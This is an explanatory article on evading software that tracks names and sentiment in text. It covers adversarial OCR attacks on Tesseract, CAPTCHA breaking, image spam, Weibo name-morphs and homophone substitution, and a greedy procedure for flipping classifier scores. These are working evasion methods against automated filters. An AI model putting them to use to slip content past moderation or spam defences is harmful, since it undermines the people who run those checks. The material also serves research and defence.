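# Evading software that reads text to track names and measure sentiment

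## How software turns writing into names and sentiment scores

Text-monitoring software collects posts, articles and images, turns them into digital text, and analyses that text mainly through entity tracking and sentiment measurement. Government agencies, social platforms and private firms use it to follow far more writing than their staff could read. Entity tracking finds mentions of a person, organisation or place and links them to one record, so that "Iverson" and "Commissioner Iverson" count as the same individual. Sentiment measurement scores text as positive, neutral or negative, and often adds up the scores from many texts. Evasion means shaping an image or a text so that a working system misreads it but a person reads it correctly.

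Such a system is a chain of separate programs, each typically working only from the output of the one before. In an invented example, a user shares a screenshot of a message that reads "Great work, Commissioner Iverson: you ruined the harbour", under the caption "Unbelievable". An analyst wants to count the posts that criticised the commissioner this week. Whether this post is counted depends on several small conversions, any of which can go wrong.

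### From screenshot to text

A program first requests posts that match a keyword, an account or a hashtag. It passes on the image file, caption, account name and time, but not the conversation around the post. The image has often lost some quality, because platforms compress uploads. A search for "Iverson" that covers only typed text won't return this post, because the name appears only in the image.

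If the analyst's system follows the account instead, it receives the image and begins detecting text. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes this process in Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of writing into digital text. A layout step finds the regions that contain text, a second step cuts them into single lines, and a third rescales each line to resemble the model's training images. Only the line images go forward, which leaves out a photograph of the wrecked harbour beside the message and any line that the layout step missed.

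Older OCR programs then cut each line into single characters and classified each one by features such as closed loops and the direction of strokes. The newer Tesseract model processes the whole line at once. For each position along the line, a neural network computes a probability for each of 111 possible characters, and a search procedure picks the most probable string overall. The next program usually receives only that string. If the network gave a lowercase "l" a slightly higher probability than a capital "I", the commissioner's name now begins with the wrong letter, and the next program has neither the probabilities that showed the near-tie nor the image that could have settled it.

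The Unicode standard gives every character a number, such as 73 for capital "I" and 108 for small "l". The two letters look almost the same in many typefaces, but if OCR confuses them, software that compares the numbers will treat "Iverson" and "lverson" as different words. Typed posts skip OCR, so their processing starts with these character numbers. They sometimes contain look-alike or invisible characters, so many systems apply normalisation, which converts such characters to a standard form.

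### From text to a record

Tokenisation splits text into the units that a language model processes. In simple systems each unit is a word, which the program looks up in a fixed vocabulary. If the word is missing, the program either drops it or replaces it with the marker "UNK", for "unknown" (Pajola and Conti, 2021, *Fall of Giants*). Vocabularies usually hold the most frequent words, so names are especially likely to be missing. "Liam meets Noel" can become "UNK meets UNK", which removes both names. Most current language models use fragments of words as their units, so no word is wholly unknown, but a wrong letter still produces different fragments, and the model may have learned little about that sequence.

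Name recognition labels each token as part of a person, place or organisation, or as none of these. In "Paris Hilton visited Paris", it should label "Paris Hilton" a person and the final "Paris" a place. *An Analysis of the Performance of Named Entity Recognition over OCRed Documents* (Hamdi, Jean-Caurant and colleagues, 2019) follows the sentence "Pierre Van Hoydonk scored for Glasgow Rangers" through OCR and a neural recogniser. OCR of the undamaged image gave "Dierre Van Hoyoonk", and the recogniser left the surname out of the person's name. OCR of a blurred image gave "Glasgow Rimfen", and the recogniser labelled "Glasgow" a place, so the football club was missing from the output.

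Ordinary typing errors do similar harm. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) reports that added, skipped and swapped letters caused problems for tokenisation and name recognition. It also found that raising the share of unknown words in news text to the level seen on social media made recognition worse, though misspelling explained only part of the gap between news and tweets.

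Whether a recogniser finds a misread name depends heavily on where the error falls. *In-depth analysis of the impact of OCR errors on named entity recognition* (Hamdi, Linhares Pontes and colleagues, 2022) showed this with news articles that were turned into images, degraded and read back with Tesseract. The recogniser found only 250 (30%) of the 822 names with a wrong first character. Many recognisers rely on the capital letter, which is lost when OCR reads "Iverson" as "lverson", with a lowercase L. When a name's only error was a missing character, the recogniser still found it in almost 80% of cases.

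The same article divides the next step, linking, into three operations. The program retrieves candidate records for the name, ranks them by the surrounding words and other evidence, and decides whether the name has a matching record at all. The linker tested in the article retrieved candidates from a table of known spellings. The table's list of candidates for "Europe" includes the continent, a band and a music album, but the table has no entry for "Eurape" or for "lowa" in place of "Iowa", so the linker has no candidates to rank for those spellings.

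One result from that experiment seems to conflict with this, since the linker connected 304 of 324 names with a single wrong character to the right record. But people had already marked the names in the test, which removed the recognition failures described above. The linker also corrected capitalisation and punctuation errors, and it could match a damaged name to an intact mention elsewhere in the same article, whereas a screenshot of one sentence has no second mention to match. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025), however, found that in historical documents, OCR errors were more frequent among wrongly linked names than among correctly linked ones for every model tested.

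In a pilot analysis, *From OCR to Analysis* (2026) found that correcting the spelling in raw OCR output before linking names to records produced more links, but some corrections also moved a name to a different record. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), citing earlier studies, notes that correction also depends on errors staying within certain limits and following predictable patterns. Someone who introduces errors deliberately has no reason to keep them within those limits or make them predictable.

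### Three ways to score the tone

The oldest and simplest method gives each word on a list a fixed value and adds up the values of those that appear in the text. VaderSentiment, a free tool that Pajola and Conti used to find the negative words in tweets, works this way, with some extra rules. Suppose a list gives "great" +3 and "ruined" −3. "Great work, Commissioner Iverson: you ruined the harbour" then scores zero, or neutral, because adding up word values can't detect sarcasm. If OCR misreads "ruined" as "ruincd", the program counts only "great" and gives the insult a positive score of +3.

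A trained classifier learns its weights from examples that people have labelled. In logistic regression, a simple version, the program adds the weights of the words and converts the sum *s* into a probability that the text is positive, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If "great" has a weight of +1.2, "ruined" has −2.2 and every other word has zero, the sum is −1.0 and the probability is 0.27, so the program labels the sentence negative. Without "ruined", the sum is +1.2 and the probability is 0.77. Real classifiers make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. The logistic regression that Song and Shmatikov trained on film reviews classified 78.4% of its test texts correctly, and their neural network classified 90.1% correctly on a different set of reviews.

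A prompted language model gets an instruction instead of a list or a purpose-built training set. The instruction might be "State the writer's attitude to Commissioner Iverson: positive, neutral or negative." A capable model will normally answer "negative" because it can use the contrast between the two halves of the sentence, and it will probably give the same answer with "ruincd" in the text. But the instruction contains the commissioner's name, so this method still depends on entity tracking to pick out the posts to score.

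A final program groups the scores by record and by day and plots the totals as a line, so the analyst doesn't see the wording of individual posts. If the recogniser missed "lverson", or the linker found no candidate for it, the post adds nothing to the commissioner's line, whatever its sentiment score, and the screen doesn't list it among the missed posts or anywhere else.

Someone searching for the post by hand may not find it. *Lights, Camera, Action! A Framework to Improve NLP Accuracy over OCR documents* (2021) distinguishes search by word, which OCR makes possible, from search by entity, which also needs name recognition. An exact search for "Iverson" fails at both levels. In *Au-delà du CER et du WER*, Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues measured the damage with 400 queries over 40,724 documents. They changed one character in every word of every name and scored the ranking of the results on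 a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for standard keyword search fell from 0.389 to 0.145. Making the same change to all the words outside names, a much larger share of the text, lowered it only from 0.397 to 0.297. Approximate matching, which accepts near-misses, held up far better with one wrong character per word (0.401 to 0.341), but fell to 0.148 with five. If someone does search for the name, a system with approximate matching would therefore have a fair chance of finding "lverson".

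### The two conditions of evasion and its four goals

All these errors could be accidents. They show how fragile the later stages are, but not how often deliberate attempts to cause errors succeed. Evasion in the strict sense requires a perturbation, which is a change made to an image or text to cause a misreading. The perturbation must change the machine's reading without changing the human reading.

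Some published examples of attacks may not meet the first condition. Pajola and Conti give the example of "I hate this album" with "hate" cluttered by stray letters, which may well hide the insult from a reader as well as a classifier. *Adversarial natural language processing*, a 2025 review by Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, illustrates attacks on single words by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". That is a poor illustration, because the new sentence means the opposite, so a classifier that scores it as negative is correct.

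Researchers usually replace "the human reading stays the same" with something they can compute. In Song and Shmatikov's notation, *f* is the model, *x* the original input, *x′* the altered one, and *D*(*x*, *x′*) a distance that must stay below a threshold. This works tolerably well for images, since faint changes to a few pixels rarely alter what a person sees. It works poorly for text, since deleting one letter turns "I hate you" into "I ate you", as Pajola and Conti point out, while adding a long string of invisible characters changes nothing a reader can see.

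Evasion causes the software to derive the wrong text, labels and scores from a post, such as a screenshot, but leaves the stored post unchanged. It differs from a breach, which involves unauthorised access to stored data, and from poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from.

People who try to evade the software can have quite different goals, which affect the count in different ways. Suppose ten posts mention Iverson this week, and six of them are negative.

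- Hiding the name removes a negative post from the commissioner's record. The count falls to nine, and the negative share from 60% to 56%.
- Changing the name to another one does the same, and also adds a complaint to somebody else's record. Song and Shmatikov made Tesseract read the signature "Terry" in an email as "Jerry".
- Flipping the score keeps all ten posts in the count but turns a complaint into praise, so that the negative share drops to 50%. One film review went from a positive score of 0.91 to 0.07 after the same two researchers altered its image.
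- Making the text unreadable removes the post as hiding the name does, but leaves a trace. Tesseract rejects an image with too much perturbation and returns nothing, and an operator can count empty results and send them to a person.

A plausible wrong name is thus harder to notice than gibberish. It is also harder to produce.

### What the attacker knows

That difference in difficulty corresponds to the distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *t*, where *t* is the correct text. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong output, *f*(*x′*) = *t′*. Almost any misreading will hide Iverson's name, but turning it into a colleague's name requires getting every letter and the length right. The distinction disappears for a scorer that outputs only "positive" or "negative", because the only wrong answer is the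 opposite one.

The attacker's knowledge of the system matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which pixels or letters to change. Song and Shmatikov assumed the attacker also had access to every stage from the layout step to the program that scores the OCR output. That assumption is fair for Tesseract, whose code and trained model are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs and learns by submitting many variants and comparing the results. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the two as separate branches of evasion.

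The person who wrote the harbour post is worse off than either kind of attacker, because an analyst's dashboard doesn't show its results to the people whose posts it counts, so the writer has no outputs to compare. The writer has to rely on transfer, the success of an attack built for one model against a different model. Song and Shmatikov list transfer among the limitations of their method, and their perturbations could fail even within a single model. A change that makes Tesseract read the "in" of "include" as "ex" may not work on "internally", because the network interprets each letter in the context of its line. Attacks on steps that many systems share, such as looking up words in a vocabulary, depend much less on the particular model.

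## Distorted images and coded names, 1997 to 2016

Long before anyone computed attacks on neural networks, people defeated OCR by interfering with a step most OCR programs shared, cutting a line into single letters. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began asking anyone who submitted a web address to type the letters shown in a distorted picture, so that automated programs couldn't flood its index. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later named such tests CAPTCHAs, for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". A CAPTCHA reverses the roles in text monitoring, because the website distorts the text and the intruder runs the OCR. The technical problem is still to change text so that a person can read it but a program can't.

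### CAPTCHAs and the cutting of letters

OCR already made virtually no errors on printed text in European scripts when it was clearly segmented, meaning that a program could tell where one letter stopped and the next began, according to *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (2014). Accuracy fell on poor images. CAPTCHA designers made letters hard to separate by pushing them together until they touched, drawing lines through them and varying the colours. Some commercial programs were easier to defeat because, according to *An optimized system to solve text-based CAPTCHA* (2018), they worked well only on black-and-white images or on text without background noise.

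Cutting an image in the wrong place harms recognition more than a smudge does. If the program slices an "m" down the middle, its classifier assigns a letter to each half, although neither half is a letter. If it fails to separate a touching "r" and "n", it will probably report an "m". People instead use the whole word to decide where the letters are. *A Study of CAPTCHAs for Securing Web Services* (2011) concluded that an attack's success depended heavily on how accurately it cut up the image.

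People who wanted to break CAPTCHAs therefore worked mainly on better ways to separate the letters. Their programs cleaned the image, cut it into letters and classified each one. The simplest method is to count the dark pixels in every column and cut where the count drops to nearly zero, but this fails when letters lean over one another. *CAPTCHA Types and Breaking Techniques* (2023) describes several improvements, including "snake" segmentation, which looks for a winding path between two letters instead of a straight gap. Another, colour filling, gives each connected patch of ink its own colour and counts its pixels. If a patch is too small to be a letter, the program joins it to its neighbours.

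Each improvement tended to work on one CAPTCHA design. *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs Based on Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) reviews a refined version of column counting that handled several kinds of joined letters but worked poorly on italics. Another method separated overlapping letters, but only with the type of interference it was built for. A website could therefore recover from an attack by changing its CAPTCHA design, and the attackers had to start again.

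Even so, attackers made progress. Gimpy, an early CAPTCHA from Carnegie Mellon, showed distorted and overlapping dictionary words. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) reports that a program that compared letter shapes solved it 33% of the time. The paper also mentions a low-cost attack that located every character in CAPTCHAs from Microsoft, Google and Yahoo.

A 33% success rate was enough to defeat a CAPTCHA, because a program can easily try again and will get through after about three attempts. A monitoring agency has only one image of each post, so an OCR program with the same success rate would miss two thirds of the posts. A distortion that fails as a CAPTCHA can therefore still hide many posts from monitoring. However, a CAPTCHA solver must get the whole string right. If it reads each letter correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves only 53% of six-letter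 strings (0.9 to the sixth power). Entity tracking with approximate matching can often recover a name with one wrong letter.

Neural networks then made it unnecessary to separate the letters, the step that the designers had been attacking. The 2020 review describes a solver that takes in the whole image without cutting or cleaning it first. It combines a convolutional network, which detects local visual patterns, with an attention mechanism, which for each letter gives more weight to the relevant part of the image. Tesseract went through a similar change when it began to process whole lines. Touching letters can still make such a network less accurate, but they no longer prevent it from attempting to read the image.

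Progress has been uneven across scripts. *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that an attack on 6,000 Bengali images, using the old sequence of cleaning, OCR and correction, solved none of them. OCR produced no meaningful text, so the test mostly measured how badly existing OCR reads distorted Bengali. It gives little idea of how well a network trained on those images would do.

Attackers could also get past a CAPTCHA without OCR by copying it to their own website and letting unsuspecting visitors solve it, a method called a "laundry attack" in the 2011 study. This works on any text that people can read, and a monitoring agency can similarly pay people to read the images that its software can't. Distortion makes reading more expensive, which matters most when there are millions of images.

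### Spam moves into pictures

In the mid-2000s, spammers used images to get past email filters that scored only the typed words in the subject line and body. They put the advertisement, often for cheap shares or medicines, in an attached picture and left the body empty or filled it with harmless prose. At first, they didn't need to distort the text in the picture.

Giorgio Fumera, Ignazio Pillai and Fabio Roli responded in 2006 by proposing a filter that ran OCR on the attached images and passed the output to the kind of text classifier already used on typed email. This design can tolerate a fair number of OCR errors. If an advertisement contains twenty words typical of spam, the classifier can still recognise it when OCR misreads five of them. Entity tracking tolerates fewer errors, because a post may contain the commissioner's name only once.

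Spammers responded with distortions much like those in CAPTCHAs, including speckled backgrounds, stray lines and uneven rows of letters. They also varied each copy slightly so that filters couldn't match it to earlier ones. But they couldn't distort the text as heavily as CAPTCHA designers could, because a website can require visitors to decipher a word, while people will just delete an advertisement they can't read.

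The distortion also gave filters something new to detect. Fumera, Pillai and Roli, working with Battista Biggio, later looked for broken letters and background noise as signs of spam. Such a filter doesn't need to read the text. A political post in an image that defeats OCR can likewise draw attention because so few ordinary images look like it.

OCR in a spam filter can fail even on images that no spammer has distorted. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, includes a test image to check that the OCR program Tesseract works. On some installations the test failed because Tesseract read "XJ" as "X]J", according to SA Bugzilla's *t/extracttext.t tesseract test fails on some installations* (2022). The person who reported this redrew the image in a different typeface, which seemed to help.

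### ZXX, a typeface made as a protest

In *Making Democracy Legible*, the graphic designer Sang Mun describes spending a year on a typeface meant to confuse OCR. He had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) for two years during his service in the Korean military, and he objected to surveillance of the public. He released the typeface for free in May 2012 and called it ZXX, after the code the Library of Congress uses for items with "no linguistic content".

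ZXX has six styles, including two plain ones. The Dish's *Words Hidden In Plain Sight* (2013) quotes a description of the disguised styles, in which "Camo" covers parts of the letters with camouflage-like blobs and "Noise" spatters them with marks. Mun wanted the typeface to make text-reading software output wrong text in some cases and no text in others. An operator is less likely to notice wrong text than missing text.

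The evidence that ZXX worked is thin. Mun tested several OCR programs while drawing the letters, and he published a screenshot of one program's attempt to read the typeface. His examples show that OCR could read the plain bold style but not a mixture of styles. He doesn't report the number of samples or an error rate. *Fonts design-shapes processing of text information structures* (2019) also states that the fonts counter OCR, but without a measured rate. ZXX probably confused some OCR programs of 2012 on some samples.

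Betancourt (2013), in *ZXX and Cryptographic Typefaces*, stressed that ZXX was illegible to the OCR software that existed when Mun made it. A CAPTCHA generator can distort every image differently, but every "A" in a given ZXX style is the same, as in any typeface. Since ZXX is free to download, an OCR developer could train software on millions of lines printed in it.

A typeface changes only how characters look, so monitoring software receives an email typed in ZXX as ordinary text. McDonough wrote in Digital Trends that nearly all the data the NSA collected was already digital, so an analyst could select the text and switch it to Times New Roman. ZXX could help only with text on paper or in scans and screenshots. She concluded that the project's purpose was to make people think about surveillance, which fits Mun's description of it as a call to action, "both practically and symbolically".

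### Names that software reads correctly and still misses

Chen, Zhang and Wilson describe Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service similar to Twitter, as a place for political commentary that state media didn't carry. Weibo was also censored, and users hid politicians' names by replacing them with nicknames, puns and similar-sounding words, a method that doesn't depend on OCR. Researchers call such a substitute an entity morph. It is a form of coded language, an agreed substitute that insiders understand and software may not.

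*Be Appropriate and Funny* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) explains how one coded name worked. Weibo users called Zhou Yongkang, a senior politician, "Instant Noodles" because his given name shares the character "kang" with Master Kang, a well-known brand of noodles. OCR and a tokeniser can both read "Instant Noodles" perfectly, but a name recogniser will treat it as food, and a linker has no basis for retrieving Zhou's record.

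Software that misses a coded name fails differently from software that misreads a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA contains the correct letters in distorted form, so a developer can train a program on more distorted images until it finds them. A post about instant noodles doesn't contain the name "Zhou Yongkang", which readers infer from what they know about noodle brands, politicians and the week's news. Spelling correction can't help because nothing is misspelt, and the software produces no garbled output that would alert an operator.

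The disguise also misleads people who lack the background knowledge, a drawback that a distorted image doesn't have. In the terms set out earlier, a morph counts as evasion only for readers who understand it.

People seldom used coded names only to avoid censors. Zhang and colleagues classified 548 such names, called morphs, and attributed only 6.6% purely to censorship. Another 15.8% expressed strong feeling or sarcasm, and 25.9% were meant to be funny or vivid. Many of the rest mixed these purposes. An analyst who treats every unresolved nickname solely as an attempt to hide will usually be wrong, though the nickname will distort the count whatever its purpose.

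Sarcastic coded names can also distort sentiment measurement. After a train collision in 2011, the official Wang Yongping publicly called a girl's survival a miracle, and users began to call him "Miracle Brother". A word list that gives "miracle" a positive value would raise the score of posts that used the name to mock him.

### Working out who a morph refers to

Hongzhao Huang and colleagues published an early method for resolving morphs in 2013, in *Resolving Entity Morphs in Censored Data*. It assumed that if a morph such as "Instant Noodles" appears beside the same people, places and events as a real name such as "Zhou Yongkang", the two probably refer to one person. The program built a network of these connections and compared the paths that linked a morph to each candidate. It also used timing, since mentions of a morph and of the real name should rise and fall together. A model trained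 on morphs that people had already decoded then ranked the candidates.

The method had two large limitations. It didn't find morphs itself, so somebody had to give it a list. It also pooled all the appearances of a morph and produced one answer for them, although a phrase can be a morph in one post and have its ordinary meaning in the next.

In *Context-aware Entity Morph Decoding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2015) tried both to find morphs in raw posts and to match them to real names. They first tested a standard name recogniser on morphs, and it reached an F-score of only 6%. The F-score combines precision (*P*), the share of a program's answers that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of relevant items that it finds. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so the score is low if either share is low.

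The researchers' system first looked for terms with typical features of morphs, such as a common surname followed by characters that are unusual in a given name, or a term that sounded exactly like a dictionary entry but used different characters. This step reduced 15,108 distinct terms to 888 candidates. It kept 80.1% of the morphs and discarded the rest before the system tried to identify whom they referred to.

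Next, the system had to decide whether each appearance of a candidate really was a morph. "Conquer West King" was the title of Wu Sangui, a historical ruler, but Weibo users also applied it to the politician Bo Xilai. The researchers connected mentions that seemed to have the same meaning or that came from socially linked posts, and then chose labels *y* (1 for a morph, 0 for an ordinary use) that minimised

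*Q* = *μ* Σ(*yᵢ* − *yᵢ*⁰)² + ½ Σ *Wᵢⱼ*(*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*)².

The first sum grows when the program's label differs from the label *y*⁰ that a person supplied. The second grows when two mentions with a strong connection *W* receive different labels, and *μ* sets the balance between the two sums. Labels can thus spread through the network from a few examples to hundreds of unlabelled ones. At this step the system reached a precision of 88.2% and a recall of 77.2%.

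Finally, it matched each morph to a person. It discarded candidates whose names didn't appear in the right period, which removed 86% of the wrong ones and kept the right one for 98.5% of morphs. It ranked the rest with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the words around each term, so terms used in similar contexts get similar lists. The results depended heavily on the training text. The nearest terms to "Conquer West King" all related to Wu Sangui when the embeddings came from Wikipedia, but most related to Bo Xilai when they came from Weibo posts, because the posts mentioned Chongqing, where he had governed, and his fall from power.

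Over the whole process, the new system had a precision of 41.1% and a recall of 35.9%, for an F-score of 38.3%. The 2013 method scored 36.4% on the same posts, with precision of 40.2% and recall of 33.3%, even though the researchers supplied it with morphs the new system had extracted. Both programs missed about two thirds of the mentions, and more than half of their answers were wrong. An agency that added those answers to its weekly totals would have counted many complaints against the wrong people.

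The comparison also shows a dilemma for people who invent morphs. The 2013 method needed several appearances of a morph to build up a context, so it failed on many rare ones, such as a nickname for the Taiwanese politician Ma Ying-jeou that appeared only once in the data. A new nickname is therefore hard for such a program to resolve, but few readers know it yet. As it spreads, more readers understand it, but the program also gets more evidence.

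### Morphs made by a program

The 2014 study instead generated morphs automatically, using seven methods that people already used. Its program could replace part of a name with words of a similar sound, split a character into its visual components, double a character to form a nickname, translate part of a foreign name, or use a dictionary definition of one of the name's characters. It could also borrow the name of a similar historical figure or attach a word that described the person. The program produced 382 new morphs, which nine regular users of Chinese social media rated alongside 187 that people had created.

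Raters who were sure whom a morph meant counted as 100%, those who were unsure as 50%, and those with no clue as 0%. On this scale the human morphs scored 76% and the generated ones 67%. The program did as well as people on morphs based on sound (76% against 75%), but much worse on those based on historical figures (5% against 66%) and personal characteristics (34% against 77%). It could manipulate the form of a name, but it had too little information about the person to make a recognisable comparison. The nine raters agreed only slightly, so small differences in these scores mean little.

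The researchers then ran an automatic decoder on 247 generated and 151 human morphs that readers had found easy to understand. The decoder detected fewer of the generated morphs because it was trained on human examples. But when it did detect a generated morph, it was more likely to identify the right person, because human morphs hinted at their targets less directly.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that a morph is weaker than encryption. It has no secret key, and a censor who learns its meaning can add it to a list and find every later use with a simple search. They designed their morphs to stay undeciphered long enough to get past a censor who must decide quickly whether to block a post. Intelligence analysts often have no such deadline. They can store posts and return to them once the morph's meaning is widely known or better software is available, such as the language models that researchers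 later used to interpret coded language.

### The Weibo experiment with sound-alikes

A list of known morphs works only if people keep using the same ones. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert therefore tried to produce a different substitute each time. Mandarin suits this approach because many characters share the same sound. The 12,166 characters in their sample of Weibo posts had only 419 basic sounds, ignoring tone. Users had long exploited this by writing "river crab" for the similar-sounding "harmonise", which was slang for censorship.

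Their algorithm took a censored word and listed, for each of its characters, all the other characters with the same basic sound. It gave each of these a percentile based on how common it was among characters with that sound, and scored every combination by adding up the percentiles. It then chose one of the 20 highest-scoring combinations at random. If a word had four or five characters, the algorithm kept only two or three characters of the substitute, because longer strings are rare and a censor could block them without affecting many other posts. It favored common characters because blocking them would also catch innocent messages.

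The researchers applied this to 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored. They inferred which words had caused the censorship from popular searches on a site that republished censored posts and from a statistical measure of which words were typical of those posts. They then used 12 new accounts to submit the original and altered versions of every post, and checked for 48 hours whether each version was still visible.

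| Outcome | Original posts | Posts with sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared with a closed or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average life of the individually removed posts | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

The paper's main result was that the altered posts Weibo removed had lasted three times as long as the removed originals. But the average for the originals covers only 31 posts. Another 195 disappeared when Weibo closed or froze half of the accounts, and their lifetimes aren't included. After 48 hours, about the same number of posts survived in each group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The substitution seems to have delayed removal in some cases without preventing it. A delay can still matter because readers may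 copy and forward a post in the meantime.

A discrepancy in the paper weakens the evidence that more of the altered posts got through at the start. The paper's table implies that 32 altered posts never became visible, but its text gives 46. Both give 56 for the original posts. If 46 is correct, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

More than half of the original posts also survived, although Weibo had censored all of them before. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that they may have survived because the new accounts had no followers and many posts concerned old events that censors no longer watched for. A popular account writing about a current scandal might get a very different result.

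To test whether people could still understand the altered posts, the researchers hired 22 workers through an online marketplace and showed each post to three of them. For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three reported no difficulty, which is the basis for the paper's claim that readers understood 99% of the posts. Yet the workers recovered all the original words in only 30% of the 1,824 individual readings, and at least half in 60%, even though the researchers had instructed them to expect sound-alikes. Readers could apparently follow the gist of a post without knowing every word that had been replaced. If a replaced word is a politician's name, a reader who doesn't recover it can understand the complaint but may not know who is responsible.

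The study also estimated how many innocent posts censors would have to check or block to counter the technique. The sound-alikes for an average keyword matched 5,510 posts in a sample of 11.7 million uncensored ones. At Weibo's volume of roughly 100 million posts a day, each keyword would produce 47,000 false alarms a day. A worker who reads 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check them. Automatically blocking the sound-alikes for all 422 keywords would remove nearly 20 million innocent posts a day, about a fifth of the total.

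These figures could be too low or too high. The algorithm printed in the paper divides the matches for each keyword by its number of sound-alikes, so 47,000 appears to be the number for one variant, and checking all 20 would take about 20 times as long. But the estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that censors can only block every match or read every match. The morph decoder published the same year compared words by sound, then used the surrounding text to separate coded uses from ordinary ones. It was far too inaccurate for automatic blocking, but a similar program could have shown human censors the most likely matches first. Putting the post in an image would not have remained a safe alternative either, because the messaging service WeChat later filtered images too.

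## Computed attacks on neural OCR, 2018 to 2020

When OCR programs began to process whole lines, joining or crossing out letters became a less reliable way to hide text in a picture. Researchers tried instead to calculate what would make the new programs fail. Earlier work on photographs had shown that small changes, sometimes too faint for a person to notice, could make a neural network name the wrong object. In 2018 Song and Shmatikov made similar changes to images of printed text, causing Tesseract to misread them. As far as they knew, this was the first such attack on an image model that outputs a sequence of characters instead of a single label.

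### Why a doctored letter can't be pasted in

Song and Shmatikov found that a doctored "h", calculated so that the program reads it as "f", was ineffective against Tesseract's neural model when pasted into other pictures containing an "h". The model interprets each letter in the context of its line, because several of its layers carry information along the line, some from left to right and one from right to left. The same method might work against an older program that classifies each letter separately.

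An attacker therefore has to calculate a change for the whole line. This requires a measure of how close the model is to outputting the wrong text the attacker wants, and the model's training method provides one. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced this method, usually shortened to CTC.

CTC deals with a gap in the training data. Developers have pictures of lines and the correct text for each, but no record of which part of the picture contains which letter. The positions for which the network computes its probabilities are narrow strips of the line, about three pixels wide in Tesseract, so there are usually many more strips than letters. CTC assigns each strip either a character or a "blank", then merges neighbouring repeats and deletes the blanks. Suppose a picture of the word "cat" has six strips. The sequence

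[c, a, a, blank, t, t]

then becomes "cat". So does [blank, c, a, t, t, t], and there are 84 such sequences in all, known as valid alignments. The blank also makes double letters possible, because [o, blank, o] gives "oo" but [o, o] gives a single "o".

The probability that picture *x* contains text *t* is

*p*(*t* | *x*) = Σₐ Πᵢ *p*(*aᵢ* | *x*).

The product multiplies the probabilities of the symbols in one alignment *a*, strip by strip, and the sum covers every valid alignment. If the network gives the six symbols in the example probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, that alignment adds 0.22 to the sum, and the other 83 add their own probabilities. Training minimises the CTC loss, *L* = −log *p*(*t* | *x*), which is near zero when the probability of the correct text is close to 1 and grows as that probability falls.

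### Calculating a misreading

In training, a program works out how to adjust the network's internal weights so that the loss falls. An attacker who has a copy of the network can use the same calculation in another way, by leaving the weights alone and adjusting the pixels, with the wrong text *t′* as the goal. Song and Shmatikov searched for the altered picture *x′* that minimised

*c* · *L*(*x′*, *t′*) + ‖*x* − *x′*‖².

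The first term is small when the network assigns the wrong text a high probability. The second adds up the squared differences between the old and new pixels, so it is small when the picture has hardly changed. The constant *c* balances the two terms, and a higher value makes the misreading more certain but permits a more visible change.

They first tested single words, using 120 pairs of opposites from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The words in each pair differ by only a few letters, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend". They rendered the words in 16 fonts (four typefaces, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic). Tesseract read at least 96% of the unaltered words correctly in every font. When given the altered pictures, it output the opposite word 79% of the time for regular Courier and 97% for the most vulnerable fonts. The rate was 90% or more in 14 of the 16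 fonts.

Those rates apply to words chosen because they resemble their targets. Making Tesseract read "Iverson" as "Iversen", a real surname one letter away, would be comparable. Making it read an unrelated name would probably require a much larger change to the picture, which might make Tesseract reject it.

Even a short list of opposites applies to many documents. Song and Shmatikov used a public collection of 7,945 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 2,207 of them contained at least one word from the list. They altered the image of one email, a dinner invitation, so that the OCR software read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and a five-minute visit as one of 50 minutes. This was also the email whose signature changed from "Terry" to "Jerry". A spelling checker would not catch these changes, but the new weekday had to match the new date, or the error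 would have been easy to spot.

They also changed two words in an email about NATO forces in Afghanistan. In the original, the writer welcomed President Obama's decision to "increase" US forces and expected the allies to do the same. In Tesseract's output, the United States would "decrease" its forces while the allies still promised an increase. The paper's prose reverses "increase" and "decrease", but the printed example is clear. A careful reader might notice that the word "also", used of the allies' increase, no longer fits, but Song and Shmatikov knew of no program that could reliably check for this.

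### From misread words to a false score

If a sentiment classifier is the only reader of the OCR output, the output doesn't need to make sense. Song and Shmatikov used this freedom in a procedure that chooses the wrong words automatically:

1. For each word in the text, list all words in the classifier's vocabulary that differ from it by at most two single-letter edits.
2. Try each of these in place of the original, leave the rest of the text alone, and record the change in score. Keep the one that lowers the score most, or skip the word if none does.
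3. Rank the chosen replacements by the size of their effect.
4. Make them in that order and score the text again after each one, until the score passes a set limit.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the largest available gain at each step and never reverses an earlier choice. The attacker then computes images that make Tesseract output the new words.

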